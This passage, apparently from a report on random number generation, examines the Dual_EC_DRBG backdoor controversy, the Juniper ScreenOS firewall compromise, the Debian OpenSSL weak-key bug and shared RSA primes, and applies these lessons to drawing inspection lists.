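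In a statement that Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied entering into a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into its products. The company said that it had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in efforts to strengthen encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the statement a non-denial (EFF). The denial would still be true if RSA had taken the money without knowing of a flaw, or if the contract had not been secret.

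RSA's own statement confirms that it chose the generator as its default, but the evidence for the payment comes from Reuters' anonymous sources. RSA plausibly knew of no backdoor in 2004, since nobody had yet described one publicly. Its decision to keep the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk is harder to explain.

### The evidence on intent

There is good evidence that the NSA designed the generator, supplied its points and asked NIST to keep them. Johnson's email is direct evidence that the agency opposed generating Q openly, though it is one man's account. The Snowden documents show that the agency had a programme to weaken commercial encryption, but the quoted descriptions of its aims do not name an algorithm. The link to Dual_EC_DRBG comes from the *Times*' account of the memos.

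The claim that the NSA knew d is an inference from this evidence. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the agency had created a backdoor, and Kostyuk and Landau treat the backdoor as a fact. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says only that news reports suggest it.

Nobody outside the agency has produced d for the standard points. A claimed value would be easy to check, because anyone could multiply Q by it and see whether the result was P. The lack of such a proof is only weak evidence that nobody has d, since a holder would want to keep it secret and nobody else is known to be able to compute it. Nobody has published a case in which the NSA used d to read a particular message.

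Richard George, technical director of the NSA's information assurance directorate from 2003 to 2011, also gave an innocent explanation in his May 2014 talk. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He also said he had told the standard's authors to let others use any parameters they liked. His account agrees with the NSA's reply to the ANSI group in 2005. But it does not explain why Johnson could not discuss a safer way to generate Q or, if Reuters is right about the contract, why the agency paid RSA to make the generator a default for commercial customers.

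George also wrote that the generator had no "proven weakness". In *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, the mathematician Peter Woit points out that this is not a denial, because how the NSA chose the points is classified, so outsiders cannot prove anything about it. In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in early 2015, Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called it regrettable that the agency had not dropped its support for the generator as soon as researchers found the potential for a backdoor, but he did not say whether the agency had designed one.

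The NSA might not be able to clear itself even if it were innocent. If it had derived Q by hashing a phrase, it could publish the phrase. But Johnson's email suggests that somebody picked a random private key and computed Q from it, and nobody can prove that every copy of a key has been destroyed. The public evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the NSA very probably built a backdoor. The design is flawed whatever the NSA intended, because the agency could have kept d and the standard gave users no protection if it did.

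### What went wrong inside NIST

In 2014 NIST asked its advisory committee to find out how this had happened, and seven outside experts reviewed the records. Felten concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively" to the NSA instead of using its own judgment. Kelsey lists four causes:

- NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked.
- The small group editing the standard ignored or played down outside criticism.
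- The generator had a champion in that group, which also wanted existing products to comply.
- NIST kept poor records.

Kelsey's drafting notes show how large the gap in expertise was. In a passage recommending Dual_EC_DRBG for very cautious designs, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys". According to Kostyuk and Landau, NIST had only four cryptographers when it approved the standard.

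NIST also had some reason to trust the NSA, which had strengthened the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s and later corrected a weakness in a NIST hash function. But the NSA had also pressed for a DES key of 56 bits instead of 64, which made trying every key 256 times easier. NIST was not entirely free to refuse the NSA. US law required NIST to consult it, and under a 1989 agreement either agency could refer a dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. Neither agency could then act on the matter until the secretaries resolved it. A new agreement in 2010 dropped this procedure.

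NIST has since changed how it writes standards. It names the NSA as an author or designer where the agency has contributed, although the law can prevent it from naming individual employees. It accepts contributions only in writing, and has committed to publishing and answering each formal comment. It considers NSA algorithms only after they have been publicly analysed. By 2019 NIST had more than three times as many cryptographers as in 2006. Kelsey thought the procedural changes would mostly not be enough to stop another Dual_EC_DRBG, and put more weight on independent expertise and a different attitude towards the NSA.

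The SP 800-90 series now has three parts. The 2015 revision of SP 800-90A specifies the three remaining deterministic generators, two based on hash functions and one on a block cipher. SP 800-90B, from 2018, covers entropy sources. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues completed the series in 2025 with SP 800-90C, which explains how to combine a deterministic generator and an entropy source into a working generator.

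### Lessons for joint committees

A technical committee that serves several governments may face the same problem as X9. One delegation might know far more than the others about a component, offer to supply it, and include a number whose origin it will not explain. The others may be unable to find anything wrong, and asking for an explanation can look like an accusation.

The committee can make it less awkward to ask where a constant came from by requiring every constant, whoever proposes it, to come with a derivation that all members can repeat. SP 800-90 already had a similar rule for users who generated their own points, who had to show that they had done so verifiably at random, but it exempted the NSA's points. Felten thought that NIST should have required the same check for both.

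The committee also has to be willing to reject a component without evidence of bad faith. X9 and NIST kept the original points partly because equipment already used them. A member that installs its own design early can create the same reason to keep it, so the committee should settle the constants before anyone builds the equipment.

Members with less expertise can also seek help from outside. NIST had done this when it replaced DES. It announced an open competition in 1997, and researchers from around the world submitted 15 designs and published attacks on one another's designs. The winner, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, and the NSA later approved it for classified information. NIST had few cryptographers then too, but it did not have to rely on any one contributor's assurance that the design was secure.

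## How was Dual_EC_DRBG exploited in Juniper's firewalls?

Dual_EC_DRBG was central to an intrusion disclosed two years after NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. A firewall controls the traffic that enters and leaves a network. NetScreen devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between, for example, a branch office and headquarters.

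Worrall (2015), in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, urged customers to install patches for two vulnerabilities. One gave attackers administrative access, and the other let them decrypt VPN traffic. Researchers soon traced the second to a new value of the point Q. Whoever chose that value could decrypt the traffic if they knew the matching secret, d. According to Bloomberg News' *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), no victim other than Juniper was publicly known by then, so outsiders don't know how much eavesdropping took place.

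### Juniper's two safeguards

Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS in version 6.2, released in October 2008, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Few people outside the company knew. In October 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Juniper published a support article saying its customers were safe. Juniper said ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of NIST's, and fed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG into a second generator, ANSI X9.31, which supplied the numbers ScreenOS used.

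The first safeguard, replacing the standard Q in ScreenOS but keeping the standard P, helps only if nobody knows the d for the new Q. Juniper has never explained how it generated that Q. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues saw no sign that Juniper had followed any of NIST's recommendations for generating it.

The second safeguard should have been enough on its own. X9.31 runs its input through a block cipher, and the known attack on Dual_EC_DRBG needs raw output, so even somebody with d would have learned nothing useful. But then it is unclear why Juniper wanted Dual_EC_DRBG at all. Days after the announcement, Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that X9.31 already had government approval and that most experts thought it adequate. Checkoway and colleagues also found it about 125 times as fast as Dual_EC_DRBG.

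### The loop that never ran

Juniper did not publish its source code, so the researchers worked backwards from the software that it had shipped to customers. The listings in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the 2018 version of their study, show two routines that share a 32-byte buffer and a counter. One routine answers requests for random bytes, and the other reseeds X9.31. In version 6.2, a request goes as follows:

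1. The main routine sets the counter to 0 and calls the reseeding routine.
2. The reseeding routine fills the shared buffer with 32 bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG.
3. It copies the first 8 bytes to X9.31 as a seed and the other 24 as a cipher key, and leaves the counter at 32.
4. The main routine reaches a loop that should overwrite the buffer with X9.31 output, 8 bytes at a time, for as long as the counter is 31 or less.
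5. Because the counter is already 32, the loop does nothing. The buffer still holds the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG, and ScreenOS uses it as the random number.

In version 6.1, only the main routine could change the counter. The 6.2 code looks correct to anyone who reads the main routine by itself. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug there missed it before one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted the shared counter. An accredited laboratory had also missed it, certifying ScreenOS under the US government's cryptographic standards as a product that used X9.31, although X9.31 never ran.

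ScreenOS had an undocumented command that switched off the constant reseeding, which would have let the loop run. But the last raw block to leave the device would then contain the seed and key that X9.31 kept using. Anyone who saw that block could predict the numbers that followed without knowing d, by guessing only readings of the processor's clock.

### The other changes in version 6.2

To attack VPNs, an attacker needed ScreenOS to leak raw output and had to see nearly a whole block of it. In the same release, Juniper had also changed how much of the output an attacker could see.

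| Feature | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | Effect for an eavesdropper who knows d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual_EC_DRBG, intended to feed X9.31 | The state becomes recoverable from raw output |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 requests, from system entropy | Every request, from Dual_EC_DRBG | The faulty routine runs every time |
| Loop counter | Private to one routine | Shared by two routines | Raw output leaves the device |
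| VPN nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | One nonce reveals a whole block |
| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | One connection is often enough |

The VPN protocol allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and an internet scan found that most devices used 20. If Juniper had kept that length, an attacker would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of the x-coordinate, which leaves about 2^95 candidate points. Juniper's 32-byte nonces give the attacker as much output as Shumow and Ferguson used in their test, which usually leaves only one to three possible states.

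The researchers found no cryptographic benefit in a nonce longer than 20 bytes, but most of these changes may have innocent explanations. The new generator routine produced 32 bytes at a time, so a programmer might have lengthened the nonce to match. Preparing nonces in advance makes sense when the generator is slow. The shared counter is harder to explain, because the old routine worked and the new one is otherwise very similar. As far as anyone outside knows, Juniper's own engineers made all five changes. Checkoway and colleagues attribute the result to a mixture of deliberate decisions, accidents and oversights, but no one can tell from the shipped software which changes were deliberate.

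### From one nonce to the VPN keys

NetScreen firewalls set up VPN connections with a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE), which relies on the Diffie–Hellman method. Each side picks a private number and sends the other a public value computed from it. Each side then combines its own private number with the other's public value to compute the same shared secret. An eavesdropper sees the two public values but also needs one of the private numbers, from either side, to find the secret. ScreenOS took its private numbers from the same generator as its nonces.

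An eavesdropper who knows d can therefore recover the generator's state from the firewall's nonce, then run the generator forwards to get a series of possible private numbers. For each one, the eavesdropper computes the corresponding public value and compares it with the value the firewall sent. A match confirms the private number, which the eavesdropper combines with the other side's public value to get the shared secret and the first set of keys.

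IKE uses these keys to encrypt a second exchange, in which the two sides agree on the keys for the VPN traffic. The eavesdropper decrypts this exchange too. If it includes new Diffie–Hellman values, the eavesdropper runs the generator further forward or repeats the attack with a new nonce.

The attack can predict only numbers generated after the nonce, but ScreenOS sends its Diffie–Hellman value before the nonce. If it also generated the values in that order, one connection's nonce would help only with later connections. An eavesdropper close to the firewall could still use the attack on those later connections, but one close to a single remote user might see only one connection.

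The queues added in version 6.2 usually removed this obstacle. ScreenOS kept a stock of nonces and private numbers so that new connections would not have to wait, and it filled the nonce queue first. In the simplest configuration, a firewall that has just started generates four nonces (numbers 1 to 4) and then two private numbers (5 and 6). The first connection takes nonce 1 and private number 5, so its nonce comes earlier in the stream than its private number. This order can reverse when many connections arrive at once and empty the queues, or when a firewall supports several kinds of Diffie–Hellman exchange and rarely uses one of them. An eavesdropper then needs nonces recorded from earlier connections.

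The way the two ends of a VPN identify themselves also affects how easy the attack is. In the first version of IKE, one option encrypts the nonces, which stops the attack. Another mixes a password known to both ends into the keys, so the eavesdropper has to guess the password as well. A strong password gives good protection, but one VPN provider told its customers to use the password "vpnserver". The second version of IKE leaves the password out of that calculation, so it was easier to attack whatever method the two ends used to identify themselves.

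### Testing the attack on a real firewall

The researchers did not know d for either Juniper's Q or the intruders' replacement, so they bought a NetScreen firewall, generated their own Q with a known d, and put it into version 6.3.0r12, the first release in the 6.3 series to contain the intruders' Q. They also had to update a simple checksum and a self-test that compares the generator's output with a stored answer. Their device had no certificate installed for checking software signatures, so it accepted the altered version.

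They then set up three VPNs. Two used the first version of IKE, one with a password and the other with digital signatures, and the third used the second version with a password. They decrypted each using only the recorded packets of that connection. For the first password-based VPN they used a password they already knew, so this test did not include guessing it.

The researchers gave no running time. In the 2014 experiments, the attack on BSAFE for C took two seconds and involved testing up to 30 times as many candidates, so recovering the state here should take a small fraction of a second on the same machines. The remaining steps are ordinary key calculations, apart from any password guessing.

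Checkoway and colleagues also found that an eavesdropper could identify ScreenOS devices remotely. Because of a programming error, the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. Random nonces have a zero in one of those places about once in 128, so the chance of seeing none in 600 nonces is about 0.9%. This pattern appears whichever Q the device uses, and neither customers nor Juniper could have discovered the intruders' change to Q by testing the output.

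### How Q changed, and changed back

The altered Q first shipped in version 6.3.0r12 in August 2012, then in version 6.2.0r15 a month later. The intruders had replaced Q's x-coordinate. They had also replaced the stored answer for the self-test, which would otherwise have failed. They made no other change to the encryption code.

The unauthorized administrator password was a separate change. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, it first shipped in April 2013. In October 2013, Juniper assured customers that its firewalls used the company's own points, but the latest versions were already using the intruders' point.

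Juniper did not explain the vulnerability in December 2015, but its patches let researchers compare the patched versions with the old ones. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) reproduces some of their tweets. On 18 December, one day after the announcement, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann pointed out the self-test error message "EC PRNG KAT failure", which suggested that the changed constant belonged to an elliptic-curve generator.

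The first patch put Juniper's old Q back but left Dual_EC_DRBG and the faulty loop in place. This locked out the intruders but restored access for anyone who knew d for the old Q, if such a person existed. Juniper was now relying entirely on a point whose origin it had not explained. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, defended the patch, saying that Dual_EC_DRBG with self-generated points was sufficient "notwithstanding issues with the second ANSI X.9.31 random number generator", but promised to replace both generators.

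Juniper removed Dual_EC_DRBG in ScreenOS 6.3.0r22, which US-CERT's *Juniper Releases Update for ScreenOS* (2016) announced on 7 April. According to Threatpost's *Juniper Completes Removal of Dual EC*, the replacement was HMAC-DRBG, one of the hash-based generators that remain in the NIST standard. By then ScreenOS had contained Dual_EC_DRBG for seven and a half years, and the intruders' Q had been in current releases for more than three of those years.

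### Who did it, and why the generator was there

Juniper has confirmed that an intruder changed its source code, but has not confirmed who the intruder was. OODA Loop's *Juniper Code Hack Remains a Whodunit* quotes a report that two hours of testimony at a congressional hearing had not established where the code came from.

In June 2020 three senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Juniper to ask for the results of its investigation. In the letter, reprinted in cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020), they also asked who had generated the original Q and how, and why the nonce had grown. They pointed out that Juniper's application for the government certificate it obtained for ScreenOS in 2009 listed several approved algorithms but left out Dual_EC_DRBG, which was also approved.

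Juniper Networks (2020) replied that the intrusions were "believed to have been carried out by a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". It named no country and did not answer the questions about Q and the nonce. It said it had used Dual_EC_DRBG because it relied on NIST's standards. That explains why it considered the generator acceptable, but not why it chose the slowest one available.

The letter also said that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual_EC_DRBG. In CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, Green said this was technically true, since the hackers had not used the generator to break into Juniper. They had used their access to alter the generator so they could spy on Juniper's customers.

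Several news organisations have blamed China. In October 2020 Reuters cited two people familiar with the case who said investigators had concluded that the Chinese government was responsible. Bloomberg News named a hacking group, APT 5, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had seen. According to Bloomberg, Juniper learned in 2012 that hackers had copied the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. The company reportedly took this for ordinary theft of trade secrets and did not realise that the hackers had returned and altered the code on a server where it prepared new releases.

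The document is some evidence for this, but it is not public, and the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Bloomberg also dates the administrator password to 2014, a year after the first release that contained it. China's foreign ministry told both outlets that they were making accusations without conclusive evidence.

The evidence about why Juniper adopted the generator is somewhat better. In 2016 the company told a researcher, Andy Isaacson, that it had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG to meet a "customer requirement", according to a message seen by Reuters. It later told congressional investigators much the same but would not name the customer. Bloomberg News identified the customer as the US Department of Defense, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They said the department had made the generator a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's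 engineers knew of the possible backdoor. The department declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper.

Even if this is right, it does not show that the NSA could read Juniper's traffic. A secret that matched NIST's Q would not have worked with Juniper's Q, so the agency would have needed to supply Juniper's Q as well or obtain the matching secret some other way. *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, lists questions that lawmakers sent to the NSA in early 2021, including whether it had asked Juniper to use different values of P and Q. In 2018, the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC_DRBG, but it later said it could not find the report.

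### Could a backdoor stay exclusive?

The intruders at Juniper replaced Q, the public half of the key, with one of their own, so they did not need to steal a key or solve a discrete logarithm problem. Everything else they needed was already in ScreenOS. Critics of what the NSA calls NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoors, which only their owner is supposed to be able to use, had mostly worried that somebody might steal the key.

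Nobody has shown that anyone held a key to Juniper's original Q, so calling this the takeover of a backdoor goes slightly beyond the evidence. It is also an inference that the intruders knew d for the new Q, though it is hard to see why else they would have replaced the original. The researchers did prove that changing this one point was enough to give whoever chose the new point access to the traffic.

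A defender of exclusive backdoors could reply that Juniper's real failures were a bug and poor security. If the loop had run, the new Q would have been harmless. An intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can plant almost anything, whether or not the code already has a backdoor.

The first part of this reply works only if the bug was an accident. Anyone who held a key to the original Q needed the same raw output as the intruders, so fixing the loop would have shut them out too. A working backdoor of this type has to expose its raw output, and whoever controls Q can then exploit it. If the bug was an accident and nobody held the original key, Juniper had not built an exclusive backdoor, and the case is weaker evidence about such backdoors. It would then show that a generator with room for a secret key can turn an ordinary programming error into a complete loss of security.

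The second part is stronger. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* argues that without an existing mechanism, intruders would have to make large changes and run a greater risk of discovery. That is plausible for this kind of eavesdropping, since an intruder starting from version 6.1 would have had to add a new generator, expose its output and lengthen the nonce. But the administrator password was also a small change, disguised as debugging code, and Juniper missed it for more than two and a half years. The altered Q let an intruder listen without ever contacting the firewall. Using the password left a record, though a skilled intruder could delete it. Juniper said there was no way to detect whether anyone had used the altered Q.

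Better engineering could make such a swap harder. If Juniper had used NIST's Q, anyone who extracted the point from the software could have compared it with the one in the standard. A manufacturer could also fix the constant in hardware, or publish it and have outsiders check every release. These precautions would keep a backdoor from being replaced, but not its key from being stolen. They also work only if somebody makes the comparison, and Juniper shipped the wrong Q for three years even though it knew the right one.

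The owner of a backdoor may also find it hard to warn others of an attack. If anyone did hold the key to Juniper's original Q, it would have stopped working on newly updated firewalls in 2012, but warning Juniper would have meant explaining how they knew. The US government was a major user of the firewalls, so an American agency that kept quiet to protect its access would have left US government traffic exposed.

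## How did a small change in Debian make keys guessable?

Two years before Juniper adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a Debian volunteer accidentally and severely weakened a different random number generator. Unlike the intruders who secretly changed a constant in Juniper's code, the volunteer had first asked in public whether the change was safe.

Kurt Roeckx, a volunteer, maintained OpenSSL for Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system. Many Debian programs use the OpenSSL library to create keys and encrypt connections. Roeckx removed two lines of its code to silence warnings from a debugging tool. From September 2006 until May 2008, computers with the altered version could create only about 32,000 different keys of each kind. Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian had the same fault.

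### Two identical lines

OpenSSL's generator keeps its internal state in a block of memory called the entropy pool. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) describes the two functions that matter here. A program calls RAND_add to put unpredictable data into the pool, such as data from the operating system's random source. It calls RAND_bytes to get random numbers, and supplies a buffer (a stretch of memory) for the function to fill.

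Both functions contained the same line, which mixed the contents of a buffer into the pool. In RAND_add the line was essential, because the buffer held the seed. In RAND_bytes it mixed in whatever the buffer already held before the random numbers overwrote it. OpenSSL's developers thought these leftovers might add a little unpredictability and could do no harm.

The leftovers triggered warnings from Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program and reports decisions based on memory the program never set. Such decisions usually point to a bug. Because the leftovers in the pool affected the random numbers that came out, the warnings appeared far from the original cause. Programmers who used OpenSSL had to search for their own mistakes among large numbers of these warnings. OpenSSL already had a build option called PURIFY, named after a similar tool, that left out the line in RAND_bytes.

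A Debian user reported the warnings in April 2006, and Roeckx traced them to both lines. The line in RAND_add could also trigger a warning because a few parts of OpenSSL passed the function a partly filled buffer. According to Cox, the user had suggested a correct fix, but Roeckx reasoned that since the warnings came from several different callers, the fault must be in RAND_add itself.

### What the maintainer asked

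On 1 May 2006 Roeckx wrote to the openssl-dev mailing list. He quoted the two lines, proposed removing them, and said he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG". He thought the pool might receive less entropy.

Roeckx got two substantive replies. Ulf Möller, writing from an OpenSSL address, answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The other reply came from someone outside the team who had built OpenSSL with the PURIFY option and seen no warnings. He or she also favoured leaving out the uninitialised memory. Roeckx's message had not named the functions that contained the two lines. One line was already marked as optional, so a reader in a hurry could easily assume the other was too.

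Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, reports the argument that followed the discovery. Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team said that Roeckx had used the wrong mailing list and should have submitted his change for review. But OpenSSL's website described that list, openssl-dev, as the place to discuss the library's development, and its documentation did not mention the address Laurie recommended. Möller may have meant only that Roeckx could remove the lines while debugging. Laurie's point about review is stronger, since anyone who compared the old and new files would have had a good chance of seeing that RAND_add no longer added anything.

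The messages are good evidence that the damage was accidental. A saboteur could have written them as cover, but that would have meant showing the change in advance to the people most likely to spot the problem.

The later repair, quoted in readers' comments on LWN's *Cryptographic weakness on Debian systems* (2008), put back the line in RAND_add but not the one in RAND_bytes, so removing the RAND_bytes line had been harmless.

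### Counting the keys

Once its line was removed, RAND_add discarded the data it received but still raised OpenSSL's estimate of the entropy in the pool. OpenSSL does not produce random numbers when this estimate is too low, but the estimate now rose whether or not the pool gained any entropy, so the safeguard was useless.

*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) describes what an attacker needed to know to reproduce the output. The pool started as all zeros, and its later contents depended on the order in which the program called the two functions, the number of bytes in each call, and the program's process number. A key-generating program made much the same calls every time, so in practice only the process number varied.

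RAND_bytes mixes in the process number because a program can split into two running copies, which would otherwise produce the same "random" numbers. This step also helped to hide the bug. Cox points out that without it, the broken generator would have produced the same output every time, and somebody would probably have noticed long before the stable release.

Process numbers on Debian ran from 1 to 32,767, because the kernel uses 0 and the count restarts before it reaches 32,768. The Debian Wiki therefore counts 32,767 possible streams of random numbers on each type of processor. OpenSSL mixed in the process number as it was stored in memory, and processors differ in how many bytes they use for it and the order in which they store them. These differences divided Debian's processors into three groups, so there were 3 × 32,767 = 98,301 possible streams in total.

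OpenSSL's command-line tools look for a file of saved random data in the user's home directory. Yilek and colleagues found that the bug made the tools ignore the file's contents, but their output still depended on whether the file existed. When it was missing, the output also depended on the version of OpenSSL. To cover all three cases, the team generated 294,912 keys for each key size, which corresponds to about 18 bits of entropy.

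Generating a full set of keys took hours to days. After that, an attacker could look up any public key in the set and read off its private key. Longer keys were no safer, since they came from the same few seeds.

### How people noticed

Each stream looked random on its own, so Cox could not think of a test on a single running program that would have caught the fault. The repetition showed only when someone compared keys made by different processes.

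If each of 32,767 keys is equally likely, a collection of only 214 has an even chance of containing two that match, and a collection of 1,000 should contain about 15 matching pairs. If the keys came from a generator with a sound 128-bit seed, the collection would need about 2 × 10^19 keys for an even chance of a match. A single unexplained match is therefore strong evidence of a fault.

A system administrator saw in 2007 that many servers shared keys, but did not report it. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by the administrator, who worked at a marketing company in Reno, Nevada, and used a script to set up virtual servers. A few months after Debian's stable release of April 2007, the administrator noticed that more than half of the new servers had the same SSH host key, and that smaller groups shared other keys. SSH is a protocol for logging in to other computers,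 and the host key proves a server's identity.

The administrator could not reproduce the problem on test servers, so replaced the duplicate keys and stopped investigating. The reason for the failure became clear only after Debian's announcement. On a normal installation, the script started the same number of programs in the same order after each boot, so the key generator always had the same process number. In the tests, the administrator ran a few extra commands to see what was happening, which changed the process number and therefore the key.

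The next known sign of the flaw appeared at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (Palmer, 2024) describes how Palmer helped GitHub speed up its logins in April 2008 by looking up users' SSH keys in a database. In early May, some users found that they could get into other people's files. Two users who did not know each other had the same key, and then a second pair appeared with a different shared key. Palmer's new code was suspected first. Only days before the announcement, GitHub worked out that all the users involved said they ran Debian or Ubuntu.

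Luciano Bello, whom Debian credits with the discovery, also came across it by accident. In a chat quoted by a reader of Cox's article, Bello said he had needed many prime numbers and had sometimes got the same ones. Another reader recalled him saying he had got the same certificate five times in 24 hours. Unlike the administrator and GitHub, he could investigate the cause without having to keep a business running.

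Debian published its warning, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), on 13 May 2008. Weimer told users to replace every key that the faulty versions had created. He also told them to treat any DSA key used on an affected machine as compromised, even if it had been created elsewhere, because, as in the attacks on TLS servers, anyone who guesses the random number behind a single signature can work out the key. The same day, GitHub confirmed in *SSH Keys Generated on Debian/Ubuntu Compromised* (2008) that the warning matched what it had been seeing.

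Edge notes that Debian's repair had been visible in a public code archive for five or six days before the advisory, which gave any attacker who noticed it a head start. He knew of no reported attacks at that point, though an attacker who logged in with a guessed key would have looked like the key's owner.

### Six months of daily scans

Installing the repaired library did not change existing keys. Administrators also had to create new keys and, for most web servers, get a new certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches that a key belongs to a website.

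Yilek and colleagues measured how quickly they did this, using a list of 59,100 encrypted web servers that people at the University of California, San Diego had recently visited. Starting on 17 May 2008, four days after the announcement, the researchers contacted each server about once a day for 173 days and checked its public key against a list of weak keys. Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 (1.4%) had a weak key at some point.

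| Outcome after 173 days | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a sound key | 507 | 68% |
| Still using a weak key | 206 | 27% |
| Stopped answering | 38 | 5% |

Earlier studies of serious software flaws had found a burst of repairs in the first few weeks and almost none afterwards. With the Debian flaw, administrators kept replacing keys at a steady rate for five or six months. Some probably just renewed their certificates when the old ones expired. Others may have had a reason to wait, because most browsers did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. An attacker who had already worked out the private key could therefore keep impersonating the site after its owner replaced the key.

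Some certificate authorities made the problem worse. The team saw 34 cases in which a server got a new certificate but still had a weak key. In 24 of these, an authority had certified the same weak key again. Another 22 servers began the study with sound keys and later switched to weak ones.

### The same keys, years later

In 2015 the programmer Ben Cartwright-Cox compared GitHub users' public keys with the list of weak Debian keys. According to InfoQ (2015), he found weak keys on accounts connected with Spotify, Yandex and the core of the Python programming language. GitHub revoked them on 5 May 2015, almost exactly seven years after it first saw duplicate keys.

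Some companies were still using Debian's weak keys to sign their email in 2024. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, checked 355,055 published email-signing keys and found that 855 were on the Debian list, including keys for Cisco and Oracle. Only 22 of these were distinct, and 777 of the records contained the same key, mostly because they pointed to a single email marketing company. Anyone could have used the weak keys to forge signed messages that would pass as genuine. Böck suspects that many companies set up their signatures in 2007, when the standard was new, and never changed the key.

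Lenski (2025) collected about 20 million keys during 2024 for *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*. He found Debian's weak keys on 12 SSH servers, on 14 web and other encrypted servers, and in the accounts of five users of code-sharing sites. Two of the SSH servers each had two weak keys with consecutive process numbers, presumably because the same installation made one right after the other. He found no weak keys in recent public logs of certificates, which suggests that certificate authorities now check for them.

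### Keys that share a prime

The Debian bug produced whole keys that matched. Two surveys in 2012 found a less obvious kind of repetition that also exposed private keys.

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Nobody knows how to find the primes quickly from one such number, but finding them is easy if two keys share a prime. For example, if two keys contain 3,127 and 3,233, the difference between the numbers is 106, and dividing 3,127 by 106 leaves a remainder of 53. Since 53 divides 106 exactly, it is the greatest common divisor of the two numbers. Dividing each number by 53 then gives the other primes, 59 and 61. This method doesn't require factoring either number, and it takes a tiny fraction of a second even on numbers hundreds of digits long.

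*When RSA Fails* (2025) summarises the larger survey, in which Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected about six million web certificates and six million SSH host keys. Comparing six million keys pair by pair would have taken about 30 years, but a bulk method took 1.3 hours and cost $5. The bulk method exposed the private keys of more than 64,000 web servers, most of them in routers, firewalls and similar devices.

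These devices often created their keys as soon as they first started, before they had collected enough entropy. Two devices in the same state will compute the same first prime. If their generators then receive slightly different input, such as the time on each device's clock, their second primes will differ. The keys look unrelated, so a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

Shared primes have since become rare. Lenski found none among about 11.5 million RSA keys, except in Debian's keys. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues collected 31.6 million keys belonging to SSH users in two scans for *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025), and found 149 keys with common or small factors in January 2025.

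Researchers continue to find new faults in large collections of keys. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes keys that contain regular blocks of zeros, in two patterns. The researchers recovered 603 RSA and 74 DSA private keys, and traced one pattern to a programming error in CompleteFTP, a file transfer program. They have not explained the other pattern. Schneier on Security's *Factoring RSA Keys with Many Zeros* (2026) says it appears in certificates issued to several large organisations. *DROIDCCT* (2026) reports tests of 505 million RSA keys generated on Android phones. Only 94 were weak, about one in five million, and most came from one type of security chip.

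### The LuBian wallets

A small seed can be costly even when no two outputs match. LuBian was a large Chinese bitcoin mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. In December 2020 somebody moved about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $3.5 billion, out of its wallets. The loss became widely known only in August 2025, when the analysis firm Arkham described it. The software that created the wallets used a 32-bit seed, so there were only about 4.3 billion possible seeds.

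Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone who suspected the flaw could generate the addresses that belong to each seed and check which ones held money. This search can succeed even if no wallet is repeated, but it requires a good guess about how the software worked. An attacker has as much reason as a researcher to make that guess, but no reason to publish the result.

### One inspection list a quarter

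An inspectorate that draws one list a quarter produces far fewer outputs than any of these collections contains. Suppose it picks 10 of 100 sites with a generator that has Debian's fault, and that each of the 32,767 possible lists is equally likely. After ten years it will have drawn 40 lists, and the chance that any two match is about 2.4%. After 20 years the chance is about 9%, and it takes more than 53 years to reach 50%.

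Even this may be too optimistic. If the treaty parties add three sites to the register, the same seed will generally produce a different list, so comparing the lists wouldn't show that a seed had been reused. To detect that, the inspectorate would have to keep and compare the seeds or the raw random numbers.

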